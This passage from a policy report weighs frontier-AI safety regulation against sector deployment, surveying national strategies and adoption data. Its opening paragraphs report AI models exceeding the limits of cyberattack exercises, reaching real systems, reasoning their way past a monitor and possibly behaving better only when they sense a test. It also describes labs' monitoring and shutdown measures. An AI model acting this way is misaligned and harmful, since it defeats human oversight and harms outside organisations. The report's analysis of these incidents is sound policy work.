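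Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they had pursued their tasks recklessly. Investigators tested this by returning to points in the record and changing what the model saw. Stronger hints that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but made little difference to what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, but it continued on most reruns.

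These incidents are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than headlines about escaped AI might suggest. The models had instructions to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. They did not hide their actions, work with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. It also searched about 481 million other records and found nothing similarly severe, although it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

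They are stronger evidence that developers cannot yet predict what their models will do. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident even afterwards, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious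 Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether improvements of this kind come from better training or from the models' awareness that they are being tested. If awareness is the reason, the improvement may disappear in real use.

### OpenAI's training pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company gave two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy.

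During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its test environments and expanded its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to either establish that the alarm is false or pause the work. Part of the monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, which doesn't always accurately explain why the model acts (Fortune, 2026).

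In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described its new safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now takes place offline, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

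The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks and survive commercially, but they are much weaker evidence about a long halt. OpenAI chose when to stop, what to stop and when it was safe to resume, and a newer version of Astra was on the market by December. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Frontier companies preferred the word "pacing" and had signed a joint letter in favour of it. Anthropic said at the time that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary.

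### METR's reviews

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believed, and that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

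METR reviewed this judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

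Both sides can cite this review. A minister who puts deployment first can point out that independent experts found a low risk of catastrophe from one of the world's leading developers. One who puts catastrophic risk first can reply that the reviewers did not find that Anthropic had shown its safeguards to be good enough. A low risk that depends on limited capabilities may last only until the next model or two, but a working safeguard would still protect people after the models improved.

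The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had more access for its November review of the danger that AI might speed up AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. In the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Other governments therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

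### What supporters want, and what it would do to sector deployment

People who accept the precautionary argument support very different policies. Some would hardly affect a hospital or a farm.

| Policy | Main requirement | Effect on sector deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Developers must have frontier models tested for dangerous abilities before release | Delays services that need the newest model; leaves existing services alone |
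| Incident reporting | Developers must tell a public authority about escapes and other serious failures | Almost none |
| Safety cases | Developers must present a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable | Similar to testing, with longer delays if the evidence is hard to produce |
| Licensing | Developers need permission to train or release models above a threshold | Small if it covers only frontier training; large if it restricts open-weight models |
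| Conditional pause | Developers stop when a model reaches an agreed danger level without adequate safeguards | Existing models stay in use but improvements stop |
| Ban | Nobody may build AI of a prohibited kind | Depends on the definition |

How much a testing rule affects sector deployment depends on who has to comply. OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian and European rules covers frontier models, as California defines them, and general-purpose models with "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. A small program that screens X-rays is neither. A testing rule with the same scope would affect a clinic only through its supplier, for instance if a diagnostic service were waiting for a new frontier model.

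Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where an operator has to argue that a system is safe before using it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that a full safety case is still an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. By December OpenAI was proposing common thresholds at which all developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards. It had not settled where the first threshold would be or how a developer could pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

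If nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, a pause that lasts until someone does could turn into a ban. A government could avoid this by setting an end date in advance, or by asking for evidence that developers can produce, such as a containment test by outside experts.

Licensing could do the most damage to strategies like India's if it restricted the publication of model weights, because that would cut off the supply of open models on which India's strategy relies. A licence requirement for training the largest models would affect only a few companies.

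The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to *Reason*'s article "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (November 2026), the bill's definitions would also cover current systems. If that is right, the bill could force schools and companies to give up tools they already use. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would interfere much less with sector deployment.

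### Unknown probabilities

With assumed death tolls, one can calculate how much a precaution must reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe to be worthwhile. This responds to critics who object that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, so nobody can say how much to sacrifice to prevent one. If testing a new model for three months caused 10,000 deaths by delaying medical benefits, and a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the test would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. A ten-year halt would cause 400,000 deaths at the same rate, so it would have to reduce the chance by more than one in 250.

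All these figures are invented, and critics object that the same calculation can justify almost any restriction if the imagined loss is large enough. Precautions can also increase danger. If careful developers pause, a careless one could catch up, and limits on open models could deprive defenders of tools like the one Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on its systems.

The objection is convincing against drastic measures justified only by the size of the possible loss, but much less so against testing and incident reporting, which cost little and reduce the uncertainty that critics complain about. Cotra thinks the greatest need is for far more concrete evidence about the risk, as much of it public as possible. Even a government that doubts the danger has almost as much reason to want that evidence as one that is worried about it.

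### The human cost of delay

Delay can also kill people. If a better model would detect more cancers or design a vaccine sooner, each month of waiting harms patients, many of whom live in countries with no say over the rules. Supporters of a pause sometimes overlook these patients when they compare a large possible loss with a small inconvenience to technology companies.

The weight of this objection depends on the policy. Doctors could keep using their current models during a pause in training new frontier models, and many useful sector tools do not need a frontier model. The main losses would be scientific and medical advances that require a stronger model. A few months of testing would therefore cause far smaller losses than a ten-year halt, and the losses from an indefinite ban might be too large to estimate. Supporters of a long halt have to argue that the danger is high, because a merely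 possible danger does not justify losses of that size.

A serious accident could also delay the benefits of AI. If a frontier model caused mass deaths, governments might rush to restrict AI without taking much care to spare useful and harmless systems.

### Concentrated power

Safety rules can strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain because, as India's economists noted, large developers absorb compliance costs most easily. Several current proposals come from the largest developers. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), who generally supports stronger regulation of frontier AI, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

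Critics have a similar complaint about outside evaluators. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators such as METR access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This criticism is a good reason to give the job to a public body with legal powers, which Anthropic could not dismiss, just as a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. It does not show that METR's findings are wrong.

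A global halt would also raise the problem of concentrated power among states. Someone would have to monitor chips and data centres, and the United States and China would probably have the most influence over how this was done. Other countries might come to share Beijing's suspicion that a slowdown is meant to hold them back. Supporters reply that an unregulated race concentrates power too, since the winner could control systems that no other state can match. They have a point, but it supports rules that bind the leading companies and states first. If a treaty let the two leading states keep their strongest models but forbade everyone else to build any, fewer developers could cause a catastrophe, but other countries would depend on those two states to prevent one.

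## The case for pursuing both, and whether safety rules slow adoption

Some governments argue that they do not have to choose between deploying AI and making it safe. They say that people and firms use what they trust, so adoption depends on safety. In *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, Canadian ministers call trust "not a brake on innovation" and say that a country that protects its people can move faster.

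Safety rules can increase adoption by building trust only if they make AI safer, people notice the improvement, and the extra use outweighs the expense and delay they cause. Any of these steps can fail. Rules build no trust if nobody hears about them, and good advertising can build trust in an unsafe product.

The argument also supports some kinds of safety policy more directly than others. A patient whose X-ray an AI has read cares whether the reading is accurate, who else sees the scan, and who pays if the result is wrong. She is unlikely to ask whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen. So the need for trust directly supports checks on sector-specific AI, but supports catastrophic-risk policy only indirectly, mainly because a serious frontier accident could turn the public against all AI. A government could therefore act to build trust while doing little about catastrophic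 risk.

### The United Kingdom

British policy follows the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers. Most of its 50 recommendations concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford thought that ineffective regulation could hold back adoption in fields such as medicine, but that clear rules would give businesses the confidence to invest. He wanted ministers to keep funding the AI Safety Institute and to settle quickly how they would regulate frontier models.

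A month later, in February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and turned its attention away from bias and towards crime and national security. It kept testing frontier models, and by January 2026 it had tested 30 and had more than 100 researchers, according to the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). In the report, ministers called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth".

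The budget partly supports that description. Highways Magazine reported that the government set aside £2 billion for the plan from 2026–27 to 2029–30, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* puts the institute's share at £240 million. That is 12%, compared with about 0.2% for safety in India's AI mission. Ministers presented the £240 million as money to expand the institute's work. But the budget tables of DSIT, the science and technology department, show the institute's funding falling from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in each of the next four years, a 9% cut before inflation.

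Spending on adoption and industry is much larger. The £2 billion also funds a twentyfold expansion of public computing power for research and provides up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British companies. UKRI, the main public funder of research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same four years, according to the UK government, although some of this may overlap with the department's money. In June 2026 ministers added a £200 million fund for skills and business adoption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026).

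The balance changed in the autumn, after the summer's AI escapes. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber-defence programmes. These add up to £415 million of a package that Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts at more than £700 million. The Treasury still justified the security spending partly by its effect on adoption. The new biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, an awkward gift because the government's own institute tests those companies' models.

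There is much less binding law than funding. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in October not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but no British law requires them to comply. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government is considering using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to protect hospitals and utilities from AI that evades human oversight. Some of the resulting duties would probably fall on the organisations that run essential services rather than the companies that build the models.

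Everyday assurance, meaning independent checks that a product works as its seller claims, receives little money. The January 2026 progress report includes an £11 million fund for assurance tools and two funds for regulators worth £12.5 million together. That is about a tenth of the institute's original allocation. If trust in ordinary products drives adoption, these small funds should increase it more than frontier testing, which few customers will hear about. Ministers also expect security research to increase adoption. The institute's £5 million Challenge Fund is meant to do this by raising public confidence, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had carried out 38 of Clifford's 50 recommendations after a year, but only half of those on regulation.

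### Canada

Canada has the most ambitious adoption target. Its government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and has chosen five priority sectors: health, energy and natural resources, transport, agriculture, and manufacturing. It hopes for a 3% increase in GDP.

Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) puts spending on wider AI use and literacy at more than C$2 billion, some of which ministers had already announced. The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Nichols (2026) reports in *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator* that the November 2026 budget gave C$176 million over five years to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Its name suggests that it will probably deal more with online harm and privacy than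 with dangerous models. The same budget offers financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026).

Canada has no general AI law. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as the country's first attempt at one. The act was part of Bill C-27, which also contained a privacy reform and lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The new strategy promises another privacy law, tests of AI models and a certificate for trusted products.

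The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, argues that the government's real goal is adoption and that trust, which ministers call their "north star", is a means to it. It points out that the strategy bans no uses of AI, defines no high-risk category and places no binding limits on facial recognition or automated hiring. It also disputes the idea that Canadians hold back from using AI mainly because they lack literacy and trust. Some know that generative AI makes things up, which is a sensible reason not to use it where accuracy matters, and others have moral objections that training will not remove.

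The centre also accuses ministers of treating two different technologies as one. The priority sectors mostly need purpose-built tools, but much of the new data-centre capacity would run generative models, which far more people fear. A government could regulate a public chatbot strictly without restricting a soil-mapping service.

A government that values trust only as a means to adoption has a reason to protect people only where protection increases use. A job applicant ranked by an employer's software did not choose the software, so her distrust does not reduce the adoption figures. The same problem applies to catastrophic risk, because customers cannot see whether a model is slightly more likely to escape its developer's control, and the danger will not reduce sales until something goes wrong. A good privacy law would protect people equally well whatever the government's motive, but Canada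 has not yet passed one.

### Australia and New Zealand

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight. It abandoned them in its December 2025 National AI Plan, which relies on existing laws. Instead, it gave A$29.9 million to a new AI Safety Institute. The plan lists more than A$460 million in other AI funding, most of it committed earlier.

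Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025) collects responses from Australian academics. Rajesh Johnsam noted that safety came last, as actions seven to nine, and thought the government might have the order wrong. Javaan Chahl defended the decision, arguing that a legal definition of AI precise enough for a court would also cover ordinary software. This is a real problem for a general AI law, but less so for a rule about a particular use, such as deciding who gets a loan, because that rule could apply to any software that does the job.

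The plan did not satisfy supporters of deployment either. Dropping a safety rule doesn't by itself produce an adoption programme, and Sue Keay, who directs an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, complained that the government had only begun to assess the country's computing capacity and had committed no real investment to it.

New Zealand's strategy of July 2025 relies mainly on companies' confidence in the government, rather than in AI itself. *Why New Zealand needs an AI strategy*, from the business ministry (MBIE), argues that companies invest when they understand the rules and trust that government policy will remain "stable and supportive". The argument is plausible, but it favours predictable rules, not necessarily weak ones. A strict law that stays the same for ten years may be easier to plan around than a voluntary code that ministers could replace after a scandal.

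Lensen, in *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’*, points out that New Zealand offered companies no new money and had few legal barriers to remove. Its 42 pages of guidance on responsible use are entirely voluntary. New Zealand ranked third from last among 47 countries in a survey of trust in AI, and in another survey 66% of its people said AI made them nervous. If public distrust is limiting adoption, reassuring businesses about regulation will do little to help.

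### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers both promotion and safety. It directs the government to support data centres, training data and AI companies. The government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and its 2026 budget roughly tripled AI spending to 10.1 trillion won.

Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label its output. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must manage its risks and keep a person in charge. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must also identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

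These duties cover both everyday harm and frontier models, which makes the Act an example of pursuing both goals. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A fine that size might matter to a small Korean company but would not matter to a frontier developer, so the Act's effect on frontier risk depends almost entirely on developers' willingness to comply.

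### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the strictest AI law. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and regulates general-purpose models separately. The EU also wants 75% of firms to use cloud computing, AI or data analytics by 2030, and in October 2025 the European Commission committed about €1 billion to its "Apply AI" adoption strategy.

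The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026. Companies were to prove compliance mainly by following common technical standards, but the European standards bodies had not finished writing them, and some member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, arguing that companies would otherwise face legal duties without the tools to meet them. It was also trying to reduce the administrative burden of EU digital law, which industry had long complained about. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

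The rules for general-purpose models did not depend on the missing standards. They cover a small number of companies, which have had a code of practice to follow since July 2025, and the Commission's AI Office alone enforces them. So the Commission gained its powers over these models on schedule, on 2 August 2026, and can now demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. The EU enforces duties on frontier developers first and leaves most high-risk uses until later, largely because it missed deadlines. That order is reasonable for a government that wants fast adoption and worries about catastrophe. India plans to leave binding duties of both kinds until later.

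The Commission may soon test its new powers. It is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, and could open formal investigations in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, which describes much of what the companies were doing. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems, though by accident. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from both development and use. If the companies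 win this argument, the EU will have little power over a dangerous model until its developer puts it on sale, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

| Government | Adoption goal | Money for AI use and industry | Money for safety | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Fastest adoption in the G7 | Most of a £2bn plan, plus other funds | £240m for the institute, then £120m more | Existing sector law; incident reporting under consideration |
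| Canada | 60% of businesses by 2034 | More than C$2bn | C$50m for the institute; C$176m for a digital regulator | No general AI law |
| Australia | Broad aims: growth, shared benefits, safety | More than A$460m, mostly earlier commitments | A$29.9m for the institute | Existing law |
| New Zealand | More adoption by private firms | No new money | No new money | Existing law; voluntary guidance |
| South Korea | Top three AI power | 10.1tn won in 2026 | No comparable figure | AI Basic Act, with small fines |
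| EU | 75% of firms using cloud, AI or data analytics by 2030 | About €1bn for Apply AI | No comparable figure | AI Act; most high-risk duties delayed |

The sums cover different periods and purposes, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between the UK and the others is large enough to be significant. Canada's safety institute receives about C$10 million a year, and Australia's entire allocation is about a quarter of what the British institute spends in one year.

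### What surveys show about trust

Many of these strategies draw on a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which questioned about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. People in emerging economies, such as India and Nigeria, were more likely than people in rich countries to trust AI and to use it. One would expect this pattern if trust led to use.

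The same survey complicates that explanation. About 66% of respondents used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so many people use AI without trusting it. Canada is an example, ranking 42nd of the 47 countries for trust and 44th for training and literacy. The Government of Canada calls these two weaknesses "the binding constraints" on adoption, but it also reports that Canada ranks 15th for individual use, with 37% of people using AI. Canada's adoption gap is mainly among businesses, and a survey of the public is poor evidence of why businesses are slow to adopt AI.

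A correlation between trust and use is weak support for safety rules in any case, for several reasons:

- Use may create trust. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year without trouble will probably trust it more than someone who has only read about it.
- Something else may cause both. Younger people, people with training and people in fast-growing economies may be readier both to trust AI and to try it.
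- Trust may not come from rules. India has no general AI law and its people trust AI a great deal, while people in several European countries with the strictest rules trust it much less.
- People can trust a bad product. A rise in trust is welcome only if the product deserves it.

Research on particular products gives somewhat better support. Farida Akhtar, one of the academics quoted by Scimex, studies automated financial advice. She reports that worries about privacy and cybersecurity, and confusion about who is liable, make people less likely to keep using it, especially those with few financial or digital skills. Her findings at least identify problems that a rule could fix.

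The UK government is exploring whether to use its assurance fund to pilot independent checks in its AI Adoption Hubs, which help firms take up the technology. Officials could run the pilot as an experiment by choosing the first hubs at random, then comparing how many firms near hubs with and without the checks were still using AI a year later. They would learn more about trust and adoption from this than from another international ranking. They could also compare any extra AI use with the cost of the checks.

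### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of compliance costs come from the European Commission, which published them with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. For a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, the Commission expected the developer to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It expected a customer to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These costs are a nuisance, but they would rarely stop a hospital from buying a useful system.

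The problem for small firms is the fixed cost. The study behind the Commission's figures estimated that a company with no quality-management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The initial cost would equal 19% to 33% of annual revenue for a start-up with sales of €1 million, but at most about 0.03% for a company with sales of €1 billion. Many makers of medical devices already have such a system because other laws require it, so the cost would fall hardest on small software companies entering a regulated field for the first time.

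The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The study's researchers objected that the Center had treated far too much AI as high-risk, when the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to qualify. Because the high-risk duties have been delayed, nobody can yet check either side's forecast against what companies spend.

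Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied apps in Google's store before and after the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They concluded that the regulation drove out about a third of the apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. This should worry anyone who wants to apply a broad AI law to every small developer. But the GDPR covers nearly every app that handles personal data, whereas a duty to test frontier models would not apply to small app developers. The economists also didn't weigh the gain in privacy against the lost apps.

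Safety rules have not prevented British hospitals from using AI for chest X-rays. AI that helps to diagnose disease is a medical device under British law and needs approval before hospitals can use it. The UK government reports that AI now assists with a third of the health service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. A £21 million public fund helped by paying for diagnostic AI across 66 hospital trusts. Adoption might have been faster without the approval rules, but they may also have made doctors more willing to rely on the results.

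### One AI Act, very different adoption rates

Firms across the EU are subject to the same AI Act but adopt AI at very different rates. In 2025, Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI. The figure was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania. The Government of Canada uses similar figures to show how far Canada's small and medium-sized firms have fallen behind. About 8% of them use AI, compared with 26% in Germany and 18% in France.

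The AI Act is the same across the EU, so it cannot explain an eightfold difference in AI adoption between Denmark and Romania. Firm size explains some of the difference. In the EU as a whole, 55% of large firms used AI but only 17% of small ones. Denmark also has more workers with digital skills, higher wages, which make saving labour more worthwhile, and public services that moved online years ago. A Romanian firm that still keeps its records on paper has to digitise them before AI can do much with them. Training and basic software would therefore probably raise adoption in Romania more than a weaker AI Act would.

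The comparison cannot show that the Act does no harm, because the gap between Denmark and Romania would be just as wide if the Act slowed adoption equally in every country. The Act's high-risk duties had also not begun when firms answered the survey, so the survey could have captured at most the effect of firms expecting them. The comparison with Canada is also imperfect because Statistics Canada asks about AI used to produce goods or services, while Eurostat counts a firm that uses any of several AI technologies for any purpose. Still, Canada had no general AI law and reported less adoption than Germany or France.

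### Where the two goals compete

How much safety rules slow deployment depends on the rule and on which resources are scarce. Governments face trade-offs in at least four areas.

- Specialist staff. Few people can test a frontier model well, and hospitals, start-ups and developers want to hire the same people. Clifford proposed a government headhunting team that could recruit for the safety institute, the Sovereign AI Unit and other public laboratories alike. He also wanted technical civil servants to earn at least 75% of the private rate, but a company paying the full rate would still offer a third more than that minimum.
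- Budgets. The British institute's planned annual budget fell slightly while spending on computing power grew. The extra £120 million came only after a summer of incidents.
- Legislative time. Canada put privacy and AI into one bill and lost both. Clifford asked in January 2025 for quick decisions on frontier regulation, and by October 2026 ministers were still exploring additions to a bill on cybersecurity.
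- Approval delays. A check before release holds up good products as well as bad ones. Clifford suggested that, if regulators proved too cautious, a central body might license trials that override sector rules and take on the liability. This would speed up some trials, but at the price of overruling the sectoral regulator that knows most about the danger.

Regulators' incentives may tilt these choices. Clifford wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth, using measures such as how quickly it decides on licences. A regulator judged on speed has a reason to approve things quickly, and these measures will not count the harm it prevents by being slow.

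### Where they help each other

Testing often serves both goals. A bank that wants an agent to handle payments needs to know whether the agent stays within its permissions, and a safety institute wants to know the same about an agent that might escape. The Centre for AI Measurement, which the British government has set up at the National Physical Laboratory, could develop methods that banks and safety institutes can both use. Deployment itself can also make public services safer. The Cabinet Office reports that two pilots of frontier AI in government cyber defence helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

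Incident data costs little and is useful to nearly everyone. If developers and operators had to report near misses, a hospital could learn how an agent had failed elsewhere before buying one, and regulators could write rules based on actual failures. A reporting rule doesn't make products wait for approval. Firms may report as little as possible for fear of bad publicity, so a government would have to decide which details to keep confidential.

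Clear liability rules may be the most neglected way to increase adoption. In medicine, for example, a law that settles whether the hospital, the doctor or the software supplier pays for an AI's mistake could speed up purchases and give whoever pays a reason to prevent mistakes. Such a law would do much less to prevent a catastrophe, because a developer cannot pay damages larger than everything it owns, and after a large enough disaster there might be no working court to award them. Governments therefore need rules for catastrophic risks that apply before any harm occurs.

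## How large the gains from sector deployment have been

Arguments about whether safety rules cost too much depend on how much good AI deployment does. National strategies often merge four measures of this that can differ widely:

- Access is the number of people a system could help. India sent AI monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers.
- Use is how many people or firms take it up, and how often. AI assists with a third of the British health service's chest X-rays.
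- Effect on a task is the change in how well or how cheaply people do a job, such as spotting a tumour.
- Effect on an economy is the change in a country's output, wages or employment. Canada hopes that AI will raise its GDP by 3%.

Access does not guarantee any of the other three. A farmer may never open the text message, or may read it and plant as before. Even if he changes his plans, a flood may still ruin the crop.

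### How many firms use AI

The share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025, according to OECD (2026). Growth slowed from about 63% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. These statistics cover firms with at least ten employees and exclude finance. For some countries, including Canada and Japan, the latest figures in the OECD comparison are from 2023. OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025) reported that 40% of large firms used AI, compared with 11.9% of small firms.

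The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put the share at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed.

Other American surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey with two others from late 2025.

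| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms | Firms that use AI in any part of the business | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose employer uses any AI | 78% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose employer uses large language models | 54% |

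These figures can all be right because they measure different things. An employee whose company has bought an AI system that she never opens counts towards the 78% but not the 41%. Firms with 250 or more employees are the most likely to use AI, and they make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs, so a survey that counts each firm once gives a lower figure than one that counts each worker once.

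Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which also uses the Census Bureau's survey, found that the 18% becomes 32% when larger firms count for more, still far below 78%. Allen suggests other reasons. Executives may know more about AI use than whoever fills in a government form, or may feel pressure to say their company uses it. Firms answering the Census Bureau may also ignore minor uses.

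The wording of a survey question can by itself change the reported rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, and the reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled, rising by 7.5 percentage points. The two versions were only weeks apart, too little time for many factories to have changed how they worked.

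Online surveys tend to reach firms that are already comfortable with technology. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) is an OECD survey with 2,018 responses from small and medium-sized businesses in 12 countries. Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI* reports that 61% of these firms used at least one AI application, while official statistics put the rate at 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. The official figures give governments a better guide to AI use across the whole economy.

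A firm that uses AI may not use it much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of American adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. In the population survey in Allen's comparison, about 12% of workers used generative AI every day, and 35% of the executives used AI for no more than an hour a week. A government could reach an adoption target, such as Canada's 60% of businesses, with very little change in how people work.

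### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial provides some of the best evidence that AI can improve a medical service. When it reported its final results in January 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening had done so, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI designed specifically for mammography sorted the images into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

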